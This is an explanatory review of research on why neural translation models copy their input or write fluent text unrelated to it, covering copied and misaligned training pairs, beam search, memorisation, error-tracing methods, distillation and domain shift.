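Over the whole French–German test set, the share of outputs in French rose from 29.4% at beam width 5 to 45.5% at width 20. Most of these outputs were nearly verbatim copies, with an average BLEU of 85.3 against the source. Yang and colleagues then added a language identifier to the beam search to penalize candidates in the wrong language. For German to French, widening the beam had lowered BLEU from 17.3 to 14.3. With the identifier, BLEU was 20.7 at both widths, so wrong-language outputs account for the whole decline in that case.

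The same pattern occurs beyond copying and translation. In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, Cohen and Beck (2019) studied three sequence tasks and found that wider beams return more outputs with very improbable early tokens followed by probable ones. When they stopped the search from taking such improbable steps, wide beams no longer lowered quality. A copied sentence is an extreme case because almost all of its improbability comes at the start.

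### What happened when researchers added copies

Ott and colleagues found the problem by accident when they sampled many translations of each sentence and plotted each translation's probability against its BLEU score. For one sentence, about the first nine episodes of a television series, a cluster of samples had extremely high probability but BLEU scores near zero. In these samples, the model had copied the English nearly word for word.

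Copies were more common in the model's output than in the training data. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the pairs in the WMT'14 collections were copies, but the English–French model produced 2.6% copies with greedy search, 2.9% with a beam width of 5, 3.2% with a width of 10 and 3.5% with a width of 20. On a sample of 500 test sentences, widening the beam from 5 to 200 lowered BLEU from 41.6 to 33.5.

To show that copies in the data were a cause, they took 270,000 copy-free English–German pairs from news commentary, replaced a chosen share of the targets with their sources, and trained a model for each share. Copies in just 1% of the pairs lowered BLEU by 3.3 points at beam width 20. At 10%, the score fell by more than half in every setting except greedy search. At 50%, even greedy search broke down. The mechanism predicts this, because the first source word then gets about half of the probability,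 and the first words of all possible translations share the other half.

Copied pairs probably did so much more harm at 1% here than at 1.1% to 2.0% in the English–French model because this model had less clean data, 270,000 pairs compared with 35.5 million. A model trained on less data gives its own translations a lower probability per token, and the worked example shows how sharply this reduces the length at which a copy becomes more probable than a translation.

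This account doesn't easily explain the results of greedy search. Greedy search should drop a first word with a probability of 1% or 2%, yet the English–French model copied 2.6% of sentences under it, more than the share in its training data. Ott and colleagues don't discuss this. One possible reason is that the probability of copying is far from the average for some sentences. It may be much higher for an input that resembles a menu or a copyright notice than for ordinary prose. Their definition of a copy also requires only half of the distinct words to match, so it may include some correct translations that are full of names.

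Copies are also not the only reason wide beams do badly. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) notes that many researchers blame a bias towards short outputs. In *MAP's not dead yet* (2023), Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel used an exact search to find a Chinese–English model's most probable output for each sentence. That output was empty for 57.7% of the sentences and usually good for the rest, and copying played no visible part. Ott and colleagues conclude only that noise in the data is partly responsible for the harm from wide beams.

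Two fixes each removed most of the loss from wide beams on the English–German data from 2017. The first used a model trained on the news commentary to score all 5.9 million training pairs and dropped the low-scoring ones, which left 4 million. The second left the training data alone and discarded any finished candidate that overlapped the source by 50% or more. Combining the two worked best, scoring 0.5 BLEU points above the original model.

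Discarding copy-like outputs gives clearer evidence about the cause than the filter does, because it removes copies and little else. The filter removed 1.9 million pairs, of which at most about 120,000 were copies if copies were about as common in this data as in the 2014 collections. Some of the filter's benefit may therefore have come from removing other faulty pairs. The output rule can also discard correct translations, since a correctly translated list of names or product codes can overlap its source by more than half.

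### Would a perfectly trained model copy too?

Ott and colleagues point out that copying with a wide beam can happen even when neither the model nor the search has failed. If the copy is more probable than any single translation in the true distribution of the data, it will also be the most probable output of a model that matches that distribution exactly.

Yoshida and colleagues work out when this happens. Suppose a sentence has N equally likely good outputs, and with probability ε the data contains one of M equally likely bad outputs instead. Each good output has probability (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/M, so a bad output is the most probable of all when

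ε > 1 / (1 + N/M)

With 20 good outputs and 10 bad ones, the threshold is one third. For the abstract of a scientific paper, with perhaps 2^100 acceptable wordings and still 10 bad ones, it is about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. A sentence has only one exact copy, so M = 1, and a copy rate of 1% exceeds the threshold once there are more than 99 equally likely translations. Seven free choices between two wordings give 128. Real translations are not equally likely, so more are needed, but even short sentences are normally translated in various ways. The remark that the president cut off the speaker, for example, occurs 798 times in the English–French training data, with 36 different French versions.

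A common correction for the bias towards short outputs is to divide a candidate's log-probability by its length. This doesn't prevent copying, because a copy is about as long as a translation. Yoshida and colleagues make this point about a model that repeats its input with a probability of one in a billion. Once the outputs are long enough, the repetition still scores higher than every good translation.

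If a perfect model gives copies a probability of 1%, then 1% of its samples are copies, whatever the length of the sentence. Sampling can therefore test what a model has learned without the distortion from search. Ott and colleagues ran this test on the models trained with added copies. The samples contained too few exact copies at low noise rates and too many at high rates. They also contained partial copies, which never occurred in the training data. The combined rate of exact and partial copies matched the rate of copies in training.

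So the models had learned how often to copy, but not that a copy is always complete. Ott and colleagues suggest that a network of this kind can't easily give probability to one exact text without also giving some to texts that differ from it by a few words. The same spreading makes each good translation less probable than it should be. They think this may make copies more prominent under beam search, because copies compete with those translations.

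### Amplified by search, or overfitted?

Khayrallah and Koehn attribute the copying to overfitting, in which the model learns from the copied pairs to copy too much. In the search account, the model learns to copy at about the right rate, but beam search makes copies more frequent in the output.

The search account can explain an excess as large as the one Khayrallah and Koehn found. With the per-token values from the worked example, a model whose training data was one-sixth copies would copy every sentence of seven tokens or more. At the lowest level they tested, 4.8% copies, it would copy every sentence of eleven tokens or more, which includes most news sentences. This overstates what happened, since only 60% of the outputs were exact copies at the one-sixth level, and BLEU kept almost two thirds of its value at 4.8%. But it shows that a large excess can occur without overfitting.

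Their learning curves, in which BLEU rose and then fell, also fit the search account. A copy can score higher than a translation only once the model is nearly certain of each next copied token, and that may take longer to learn than translating roughly. BLEU would then rise until copies began to score higher than translations. Training also continued until the loss on the clean development set stopped improving, so that loss was probably still falling, or at least not rising, while BLEU fell. If the model had been losing its ability to translate, the loss should have risen.

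Some of the evidence favours Khayrallah and Koehn's explanation. At high noise rates, Ott and colleagues' models produced more exact copies than their training data contained even when outputs were sampled, so beam search can't be the cause. It also can't explain the extra copies under greedy search at the 1% to 2% level. The search account is well supported for small amounts of copies, where wide beams fail and greedy search mostly doesn't. When a third or half of the training pairs are copies, the model itself may copy too readily. Sampling from Khayrallah and Koehn's models would separate the two effects, but they reported results only for beam search.

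Yang and colleagues attribute copying in untrained language combinations to poor calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities don't match how often its predictions are correct, especially late in the sentence. But their training data contained no French–German pairs, so it never established how probable a German translation should be. When a model is uncertain about its translations, a copy easily scores higher. Bad pairs may also contribute. Yang and colleagues did not count the copies in their training data, but *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation* (2022) examined a similar multilingual collection and found that almost all wrong-language targets were in the source language.

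### Why copies in the target language do no harm

Khayrallah and Koehn's German–English model lost at most half a BLEU point from pairs with English on both sides, even when these made up half of the mixture. A translation model learns the probability of an output given an input. English–English pairs teach it what to do with English input, but in use it receives German. Pairs with German on both sides change how it handles the German it will receive.

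Some developers add target-language copies on purpose. In *Copied Monolingual Data Improves Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Currey, Miceli Barone and Heafield (2017) did this to make use of target-language text, which is much easier to find than translations. They put each sentence on both sides of a pair and mixed these pairs with the real ones, without labeling them as copies. Their baseline already used back-translation, in which a model for the reverse direction translates target-language text to make artificial source sentences.

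The English–Turkish training data contained 207,000 real pairs, 415,000 back-translated pairs and 415,000 copies, so copies made up 40% of the mixture. BLEU on the 2016 test set rose from 12.8 to 14.0 into Turkish and from 18.5 to 18.9 into English. Romanian to English gained 1.2 points. English–German, with 5.9 million real pairs, showed no clear change in either direction. Another English–Turkish model, trained on two copies of the back-translated pairs to check whether part of the gain came from using the same good text twice, scored 13.1, compared with 14.0 for the mixture with copied pairs.

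The copies mainly taught the models to keep names unchanged in translation. Currey and colleagues counted how many of the words shared by the source and the reference also appeared in the output. For English to Romanian, adding copies to the training data raised the share from 71.5% to 78.5%. In one Romanian sentence, the baseline translated the name of the ensemble Les Dissonances into English as "Les Dissonville", while the model trained with copies got it right. The outputs were about as fluent as before when scored by a separate language model, so better English or Romanian style doesn't explain the gain.

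*Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation* (Burlot and Yvon, 2019) measured how well one model can both copy and translate. In one set-up, every source word in a copied pair carried a language tag, so that the French word "resume" could not be confused with the English one. The model was then tested on an artificial set of unseen French sentences with the same text on both sides. Its average cross-entropy was 0.33, compared with 58.52 for translating real English input into French. These look like totals per sentence, in which case the model gave the correct copy a typical probability of about 0.72. It had learned to copy new sentences almost perfectly, and its translations of European Parliament debates still improved slightly, from 31.3 to 32.0 BLEU on one test set.

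The tags make the two tasks unusually easy to tell apart, so the figure of 0.33 may not hold for untagged copies. But untagged copies also helped in Currey and colleagues' experiments, and they raised Burlot and Yvon's English–German score from 21.4 to 22.2. The input's words seem to be enough for the model to identify the language, and so whether to copy.

### Copying without copied pairs

A model can also learn to copy during earlier training. Developers often start from a network already trained on large amounts of plain text. One such network, mBART, was trained to restore damaged sentences in 25 languages. About 65% of the tokens in that task only need to be copied from the input, compared with less than 10% in translation.

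Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained two English–German translation models on the same 4.5 million pairs. One started from the pretrained model mBART and the other from random weights. They measured the share of output words, excluding punctuation, that also occur in the source. After 100 training steps, the mBART model copied 89% of its words and the other model none. By the end of training, the mBART model copied 10.8% and the model trained from scratch 9.3%, compared with 8.5% in the human references.

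The mBART model translated better overall, with a BLEU score of 29.4 against 28.3 for the other model, but more of its copying was wrong. A copied word counted as an error if it did not appear in the reference translation. These errors made up 27.6% of the mBART model's copied words and 17.4% of the other model's. Multiplying these rates by each model's share of copied words shows that wrong copies made up 3.0% of the mBART model's output and 1.6% of the other's. Correct copies made up nearly the same share of both, about 7.7% or 7.8%, so almost all the extra copying that came from the earlier training was wrong. Most of the errors were in names and titles, such as the English "Marshal" left in a German sentence.

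Both models rarely copied whole sentences. Out of 3,003 outputs per model, 50 from the mBART model and 20 from the model trained from scratch overlapped the source by more than half, as did 9 of the references. The model trained from scratch therefore copied 0.7% of its sentences at beam width 5, although at least 1.1% of the pairs in this WMT'14 collection are copies. Ott and colleagues' English–French model copied 2.9% at the same width. The comparison is loose because that model was an older convolutional network and the language pair was different, but it agrees with the other signs that Transformers copy less.

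Liu and colleagues reduced the errors with a copying penalty, which they apply during decoding without retraining the model. At each step it changes the probability p(y) of a candidate token y to

p′(y) = α · p(y) if y occurs in the source, and p′(y) = p(y) otherwise

with punctuation and the end-of-sentence token exempt. They chose α = 0.7 on development data. A name that the model is sure about still wins after losing 30% of its probability, while a doubtful copy gives way to a translation. In the worked example, the penalty would lower the copy's probability per token from 0.99 to 0.69, below the translation's 0.75, so the copy could never overtake.

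With the penalty, the error rate among copied words fell from 27.6% to 16.8%, and the number of outputs overlapping the source by more than half fell from 50 to 20. Correct copies still made up about 7.7% of the output. BLEU rose by only 0.2 points, to 29.6. This small gain is unsurprising, since the penalty removed wrong copies amounting to only about one output word in 70. The penalty reduced speed by less than 1%.

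The best setting depends on the text. Liu and colleagues also trained a German–English model on medical text and tested it on information technology documents, which contain many terms that should stay unchanged. Setting α to 1.2, which encourages copying, raised BLEU from 29.8 to 31.5. Copying too little is also a common fault. *Do Not Change Me* (2025) tested eight widely used translation models on 36,000 sentences containing items such as phone numbers and email addresses, and many of the models failed to copy these exactly.

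Copying can also be a stage that a model passes through. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) tested a language model on translating single words as it trained on text in several languages. Early on, its most common error on the difficult words was to repeat the source word, and it learned to translate later. It made this error less often between languages with different scripts and more often when the two words shared some tokens. Khayrallah and Koehn's models instead went from translating to copying, because copied pairs reinforced copying throughout their training.

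Some training methods reward copying even when every sentence in the data is good. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) describes a "copying collapse" in systems that learn from back-translation alone. The system translates a sentence into the other language and then learns to recover the original from the result. If it copies in both directions, it recovers every sentence perfectly without translating anything. This happened with languages that the model could barely translate at the start. The remedy was to mix in random pairs of unrelated sentences, one from each language. These pairs show the model which language to write in, even though they carry no information about meaning.

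## Which bad pairs produce fluent text unrelated to the input?

Misaligned pairs can make a translation model write fluent text unrelated to its input, and the kind of text depends on how sources and targets repeat across the pairs. Raunak and colleagues showed this by adding the same number of misaligned pairs to a clean corpus in each of four arrangements. When a few targets were each paired with many unrelated sources, the model sometimes reproduced one of those targets word for word. When a few sources were each paired with many unrelated targets, the model mostly translated those sources into repetitive nonsense.

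### Four arrangements of the same number of bad pairs

The 160,000 clean German–English pairs came from translated talks. Raunak and colleagues built the 21,000 misaligned pairs from the WMT'14 data, then trained a small Transformer on each mixture and another on the clean corpus alone. The table gives a small example of each arrangement, using German sentences that mean "It is raining", "The door is open", "The train is coming" and "We are eating fish".

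| Varied mismatches | Repeated target | Repeated source | Repeated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Es regnet → Prices fell | Es regnet → Prices fell | Es regnet → Prices fell | Es regnet → Prices fell |
| Die Tür ist offen → She plays the violin | Die Tür ist offen → Prices fell | Es regnet → She plays the violin | Es regnet → Prices fell |
| Der Zug kommt → He lost the vote | Der Zug kommt → Prices fell | Es regnet → He lost the vote | Es regnet → Prices fell |
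| Wir essen Fisch → The bridge is closed | Wir essen Fisch → Prices fell | Es regnet → The bridge is closed | Es regnet → Prices fell |

In the experiment, each of the 21 repeated sentences or pairs occurred 1,000 times. The researchers consider all four patterns plausible in web data. For instance, a website's standard footer could be the target for many different source sentences.

They then gave each model 21 German probe sentences, the same 21 that had served as repeated sources. The models trained on repeated sources or repeated pairs had therefore seen every probe 1,000 times with a wrong target. The models trained on varied mismatches or repeated targets had never seen the probes.

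### What the models wrote

| Added noise | Result on the 21 probes | BLEU on the probes | BLEU on the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | 20.6 | 33.65 |
| Varied mismatches | 7 hallucinations (33%) | 12.9 | 33.75 |
| Repeated targets | 9 hallucinations (43%) | 12.8 | 33.26 |
| Repeated sources | 16 looping outputs (76%) | 0.6 | 34.03 |
| Repeated pairs | All 21 wrong targets memorised | 0.4 | 33.89 |

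One probe describes an unpleasant situation that the speaker wants to avoid in future. The model trained without added noise translated it correctly. The model trained on varied mismatches produced "the us, in particular, is not alone". The model trained on repeated targets wrote that a football player "had never experienced a victory like this". The model trained on repeated sources began with "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and then repeated the same words. The model trained on repeated pairs produced the wrong target it had learned, "that is what she said".

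Of the nine hallucinations after training on repeated targets, eight were exact copies of training targets and one was a loop. None of the seven hallucinations after training on varied mismatches was a copy. The repeated-source model's outputs had very little variety, with only 19% of the possible number of distinct two-word sequences, compared with 92.5% for the model without added noise.

English-to-German translation produced the same types of output, though less often. Varied mismatches led to three hallucinations, repeated targets led to two (both exact copies), and repeated sources led to ten loops. The repeated pairs were again fully memorised.

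Of the five German–English models, the one with the highest test BLEU also looped most often, so a developer could not have detected the problem from that score alone.

### Why would repetition matter?

The experiment supports a causal link between the arrangement of the noise and the type of hallucination, because the amount of noise and the training settings stayed the same. Raunak and colleagues also suggest why each arrangement has its effect, but they did not test these reasons:

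- With repeated sources, the decoder must produce many different outputs for one input, which may make it unstable.
- With repeated targets, the encoder must represent unrelated inputs alike, so the error may spread down into its lower layers.
- With varied mismatches, the bad pairs offer many different contexts through which the error can spread.
- With repeated pairs, there are only 21 contexts, so the damage may stay confined to them.

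Their only evidence from inside a network was an attention map for one sentence. It showed a pattern that earlier work had associated with hallucination, but this is weak evidence. For *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) had professional translators label the outputs of another German–English model. Almost all the translations were correct where attention concentrated on the source's end-of-sentence token, a supposed sign of hallucination.

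A simpler explanation, also untested on these models, is based on the cross-entropy loss. A source paired with 1,000 unrelated targets carries no information about the next token, so the model minimizes its loss by predicting whatever usually follows the preceding words across all the targets. It in effect ignores the source, and a search for the most probable text tends to string together common phrases, such as "has been in the".

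Repeated targets work more like copied pairs. Suppose the model gives probability s to the event that an input has one of the 21 repeated targets. Each of them then has a probability of about s/21, and once its first few words are in place, the rest is almost certain. A translation of n tokens with probability t per token is less probable than the repeated target when

n > ln(s/21) / ln(t)

If the share of bad pairs in the mixture is s = 0.12 and t = 0.75, as in the earlier copying example, the repeated target wins from 18 tokens on. If the same 12% is spread over 21,000 different targets, a single one wins only from 42 tokens on. This fits the finding that exact copies appeared with repeated targets but not with varied mismatches.

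### How far the result carries

With 21 probes, the difference between seven and nine hallucinations is not meaningful, and the order reversed from English to German. Seven in 21 is compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 57%. The difference between 16 loops and none or one is much too large to be chance. But the researchers labelled the outputs by hand, and the test used only one small corpus.

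A larger problem is that the probes came from the same collection as the noise. In the training data, every WMT sentence had a wrong target and every talk had a correct one. The models could therefore learn to translate talks properly and produce unrelated sentences for anything that resembled WMT text. This would also explain why BLEU held up, since the ordinary test set consists of talks. Khayrallah and Koehn proposed a similar explanation for why their model rarely wrote French. On the web, good and bad pairs often come from the same kind of page, which gives a model fewer cues for telling them apart.

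A later experiment in speech recognition supports this reading. In *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, Frieske and Shi (2024) added 10,000 mismatched pairs of recordings and transcripts to 104,014 clean pairs from audiobooks, again in four arrangements. The mismatched pairs seem to have come from the same audiobook collection as the test recordings. With repeated targets, the model again reproduced them word for word, and these copies made up most of its errors. This time the problem was also visible in the ordinary score. Repeated targets raised the average word error rate from 11.4% to 27.4%, while the other arrangements raised it to between 12.2% and 15.4%.

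In speech, loops came mainly from repeated pairs and often followed a largely correct transcript, whereas in the translation experiment they came from repeated sources with varying targets. Frieske and Shi nonetheless describe the two results as agreeing. The link between loops and any one kind of repetition is therefore less certain than the link between repeated targets and exact copies.

Loops remain common in newer systems. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that 60% to 80% of the hallucinations in translations by large language models were oscillatory. In one test, 2,178 English sentences led to hallucinations in Chinese, but only 5 to 19 did so in each of the other target languages, so the sentences alone don't explain the failures.

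### Can a hallucination be found in the training data?

When the noise is natural, a developer can only sometimes find and remove the pairs that cause a hallucination by searching the training data for the output, because the model doesn't always copy a repeated target word for word. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins collected 118 fully detached outputs from a model trained without artificial noise. Only four of the 44 distinct texts among them were exact copies of training targets. Others included long passages that occur often in the training data. For a source that invites guests to open the windows and enjoy the view, the model wrote "The staff were very friendly and helpful", a stock sentence from hotel reviews.

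Some hallucinations in larger systems exactly match sentences in the training data. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) examines a family of models that translate among 100 languages. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text, and the same toxic sentences appeared across several inputs and several models. The researchers found identical sentences among the reference translations in the models' web training data.

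Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, also hallucinates stock phrases. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) merges four public lists of them into a collection of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages, including "thank you for watching" and the Russian for "to be continued". One of the lists comes from filters that developers use to clean speech corpora. This suggests that Whisper learned the phrases from bad transcripts, but it doesn't show which training pairs were responsible.

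Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, call a training pair extractively memorised if the model, using greedy search, produces the exact training target when given at most 75% of the source. They trained a large Transformer on 48.2 million English–German pairs and tested a sample of 208,242 of them, and 520 met the definition. The rate was 0.17% for pairs that occurred once and 0.32% for those that occurred twice.

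Many memorised pairs were faulty. In one, the English source is "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses", but the German target means only "Why study in Peru?". The model gave the same German when the source ended in "University Courses" or "Summer Courses", so one bad pair can spoil the translation of similar sentences. Across all 520 pairs, changing one word after the part of the source that triggered the memorised output left the output unchanged 52% of the time, compared with 8% when the first word was changed.

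Some of these errors also appeared in commercial systems. In October 2022, Google Translate translated "Madam President, Commissioner, ladies and CEOs" using the standard German for "ladies and gentlemen". Such outputs are much closer to their inputs than the one in the football player example, so extractive memorisation covers mild errors as well as hallucinations.

The model could often translate these sentences properly. When Raunak and Menezes put an exclamation mark in front of the source and removed it from the output, the model gave new translations for 339 of the 520 memorised sentences. An automatic quality score rose from 54.6 for the memorised outputs to 84.0 for the new ones.

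### Tracing errors through gradients

Text search fails when the responsible pairs share no words with the output. Another approach compares gradients. The gradient of the loss on a pair gives the direction in which training on that pair changes the network's weights. A method called TracIn scores the influence of a training pair z on an output pair z′ (an input with the model's output for it) as

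I(z, z′) = (1/C) Σᵢ ∇L(z; θᵢ) · ∇L(z′; θᵢ)

where θᵢ is the set of weights in the i-th of C versions saved during training. A high score means that training on z also makes the output in z′ more probable.

Lam, Hasler and Hieber tested a normalised influence measure on copying in *Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering* (2022). They added 176,004 of Khayrallah and Koehn's copied pairs to about three million German–English pairs and picked 40 test sentences that the resulting model copied. They then ranked 476,004 training pairs, 37% of them copies, by influence. On average, 99.4% of the top tenth were copied pairs, even though these shared few words with the test sentences.

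Their model was a Transformer, and the copied pairs lowered its BLEU score from 30.0 to 17.6. Khayrallah and Koehn's recurrent network fell to the same score with a similar share of copies. The smaller losses in the English–French experiment by Li and colleagues therefore don't show that Transformers in general resist copied pairs.

Finding some of the responsible pairs is easier than deciding how many to remove. Lam and colleagues also planted specific mistranslations, such as "January" for the German "August", each in 925 to 7,417 pairs. The influence scores dropped so steeply after the first few pairs that removing only those ranked above the largest gap in scores would have caught fewer than five pairs on average.

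Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, made the comparison sharper by using corrected outputs. They took a few outputs with errors and had people fix them. Starting from the trained model, they made one version with a few training steps on the wrong outputs and another with a few steps on the corrected ones. The score of a training pair z is

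S(z) = L(z; θ_corrected) − L(z; θ_wrong)

so a pair scores high if it fits the model worse once the errors are fixed. A small classifier then learns to tell high-scoring pairs from low-scoring ones.

To test the method on known errors, they swapped place names in up to 1.2% of the summaries in a news dataset, for instance replacing "England" with "China". With five corrected examples per swap, the method found the altered summaries with an average precision of 93%, compared with 13% for keyword search and 3% for TracIn.

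They also tested cause more directly by removing the suspect pairs and retraining. A model trained on New York Times summaries named a person absent from the article in 18.05% of its outputs. The researchers used 20 corrected summaries to find 50,000 suspect training pairs, and removing those pairs lowered the rate to 5.24%. ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with reference summaries, also fell by two points. With the same number of removals, the best of the other tracing methods lowered the rate only to 14.27%.

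Tracing is harder for large language models. *DebugLM* (2026) argues that tracing methods require heavy computation, give approximate results, and become unstable when a model goes through several stages of training on different data. It proposes training the model to report the origin of its outputs. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead traces outputs after training. It takes training steps that make an output more probable, takes others that make it less probable, and compares the loss on training samples after each. Its results agreed well with those from models retrained from scratch.

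### When a noisy model makes training data for another

Hallucinations can spread because developers often train one translation model on another's output. They do this in back-translation and in knowledge distillation, where a smaller student model learns from a large teacher model's translations of the training sources.

Raunak and colleagues used their noisy models for distillation by having them translate the 160,000 clean German sources. They also used them for back-translation, translating a million English sentences from WMT data into German. A program counted an output as a hallucination if its similarity to its source was in the lowest 1% and it either repeated a phrase or was identical to the output for another source.

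| Source of the translations | Distillation | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Original human translations | 41 | – |
| Model without added noise | 120 | – |
| Varied mismatches | 119 | 5,009 |
| Repeated targets | 688 | 7,280 |
| Repeated sources | 124 | 3 |
| Repeated pairs | 136 | 12 |

In distillation, only repeated targets greatly increased the number of suspected hallucinations, from 120 in the model without added noise to 688. Back-translation has no such baseline, but its high counts fit the domain explanation, since the input came from the same kind of text as the noise.

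The figure of 7,280 is probably far too low, because the 1% rule caps the count at 10,000. Without that rule, 176,184 of the million outputs from the repeated-target model matched the output for another source, compared with 67 from the repeated-source model. The model generated the back-translations by sampling, not beam search, so it must have assigned about 18% of its probability to the repeated targets on such inputs.

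The program's counts are rough in other ways. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins checked both of its rules against human labels. The rule for repeated phrases caught 32 of 86 looping outputs, with no false positives. The rule for identical outputs flagged 47 translations, but only ten were hallucinations of any kind. The rise from 41 to 120 could therefore be mostly harmless repeats, but the jump to 688 is harder to explain that way.

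Raunak and colleagues did not train any students on these translations. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained students on a teacher's translations of ordinary WMT data, using 12 to 48 million pairs in five translation directions. On average, the students produced 31% more oscillatory hallucinations and 13.8% more detached ones than models of the same size trained on the original pairs, and their rate of extractive memorisation was 57% higher. The students had seen only about 18% of the original targets, the ones the teacher reproduced exactly.

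Oscillatory translations were rare in absolute terms. From English to German, they made up 0.021% of the student's output, compared with 0.014% for the model trained on the original pairs, and the rate did not increase from Polish to English. The students also translated better overall, and they outperformed their teachers on the sources with the worst training targets. Distillation therefore removed some of the noise but also passed some on.

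Much of the increase in loops seems to depend on the teacher's decoding method. When Dankers and Raunak switched the teachers from greedy search to wider beams, the students' rate of oscillatory hallucinations fell below that of the models trained on the original pairs. The students' rate of detached hallucinations fell only slightly and stayed well above that of those models.

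## Do models also produce unrelated text when their training data is clean?

The evidence so far suggests that they do. A stray word in the input, input from an unfamiliar field, or too little training text in the language can cause a translation model to write unrelated text. None of these causes requires a misaligned training pair, though bad pairs can make some of them worse. The researchers trained on ordinary collections without checking every pair, so their experiments don't show what happens with perfectly clean data. According to a mathematical argument from 2025, language models will make some errors even if their training data is perfect.

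### One extra word can change the whole output

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, provoke hallucinations by inserting one token into a sentence that the model translates acceptably. They count the new translation as a hallucination if it has almost nothing in common with the old one. Many common types of translation network hallucinated under this test, and training on artificially varied data made the hallucinations significantly rarer.

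Raunak and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable sentences are the ones a model has memorised. To measure memorisation, they trained ten Transformers, each on a random 101,000 of the 160,000 pairs in their corpus of translated talks. A typical pair was therefore in the training data of some models and missing from that of others. The memorisation value of pair i is

mem(i) = M_with(i) − M_without(i)

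where M_with(i) is the average score on that pair for the models that trained on it, and M_without(i) is the average for the models that did not. The score was chrF, a measure of overlapping character sequences, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A sentence that any good model can translate has a value near 0. The pair "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" and "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" had a value of 0.94, so models that had never seen it scored at most 0.06.

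Raunak and colleagues took the 100 pairs with the highest memorisation values and 100 random pairs from the rest. They put each of 30 common tokens in front of each source sentence and compared the translations. At least one token set off a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences but in only one of the random ones. The memorised sentences produced 431 hallucinations in at most 3,000 attempts, and the random ones produced one. The contrast depends on how finely the score measures memorisation. With BLEU instead of chrF, 42 memorised and 2 random sentences produced hallucinations, and with exact matches the counts were 8 and 4.

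This test detects a large change in the output, which doesn't always mean that the output is unrelated to the source. If the model had learned "gobble" for "mjam" and switched to "yum" after the insertion, the test would count a hallucination even though the new translation is fine. Some of the 51 cases may be like this.

Bad pairs don't seem to cause this fragility. The highly memorised pairs that Raunak and colleagues list are mostly sound translations with an odd form, such as sums or repeated exclamations, although two of them leave something out. Their list of less memorised pairs includes a plainly misaligned one, with a memorisation value of only 0.08. The German means "and we had no idea where he was", but the English target is "it looks like the technological problem is solved". Adding a character can even help when a model has memorised a bad target, as in Raunak and Menezes' test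 with exclamation marks.

Rare or unknown words are a stronger trigger for unrelated text than common ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) reports a test in which researchers inserted either a frequent Romanian word or an unknown-word marker into 200 well-translated sentences. The marker damaged the translations far more, especially when inserted near the start of the sentence.

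Large models trained on more data rarely fail this way. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues tested the M2M family, trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs, by adding misspellings, wrong capitals and extra words to English sentences. The largest model hallucinated on 0.3% of them when translating into languages with little training data and on none when translating into languages with a lot. The March 2023 version of ChatGPT instead sometimes answered in the wrong language, added text or declined to translate. Most of these failures disappeared when the researchers sampled another answer.

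### Text from an unfamiliar field

A model trained on one kind of text often hallucinates on another. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained a German–English Transformer on 1.1 million pairs of medical text, then tested it on medical text and four other domains: software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. BLEU was 61.5 on medical text and averaged 11.7 on the others. For a German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it", the model produced "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

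One of the researchers judged 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced them. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but did not convey the source. The rate was 2% on medical text and averaged 35% in the other domains. The human reference translations were also judged to be hallucinations 2% of the time, so the medical figure may only reflect strict judging or faulty test pairs.

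Unknown words can't fully explain the failures. Between 18% and 20% of the words in the software, Koran and subtitle tests were absent from the training data, yet BLEU was 17.1 on software, 1.1 on the Koran and 3.4 on subtitles. The texts were also translatable. When Müller and colleagues trained a model on all five domains, average BLEU on the same four tests rose to 35.4, although the Koran and the subtitles remained much harder than the rest.

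Domain shift, rather than bad pairs, may therefore explain the unrelated text. The medical corpus may have contained misaligned pairs, but they would have affected the medical test too, where hallucinations were no more common in the model's output than in the human references. The design of the system also matters. A phrase-based statistical system trained on the same data hallucinated on only 4% of the out-of-domain sentences. It builds its output from stored translations of the source phrases, whereas nothing forces a neural decoder to cover the whole source.

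### Why a bad start leads to fluent nonsense

In training, a model continues correct text, but in use it has to continue its own output. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich (2020) proposed in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* that it makes models rely too much on the words they have just written, so they can't recover from a wrong beginning.

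To test this, they trained a model on the same medical data with cross-entropy and then continued with minimum risk training, in which the model learns from its own outputs. For a source x with reference y, it minimises

R = Σ P(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y)

where the sum runs over candidate translations ỹ sampled from the model (four per sentence), P is the model's probability for each candidate, rescaled so that the four add up to 1, and Δ is 1 minus the candidate's BLEU score on a scale from 0 to 1. A fluent but unrelated candidate has a Δ near 1, so training pushes its probability down.

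The table shows the share of out-of-domain translations that two German speakers judged to be hallucinations.

| Training | Beam width 1 | Beam width 4 | Beam width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| Cross-entropy, then minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% |

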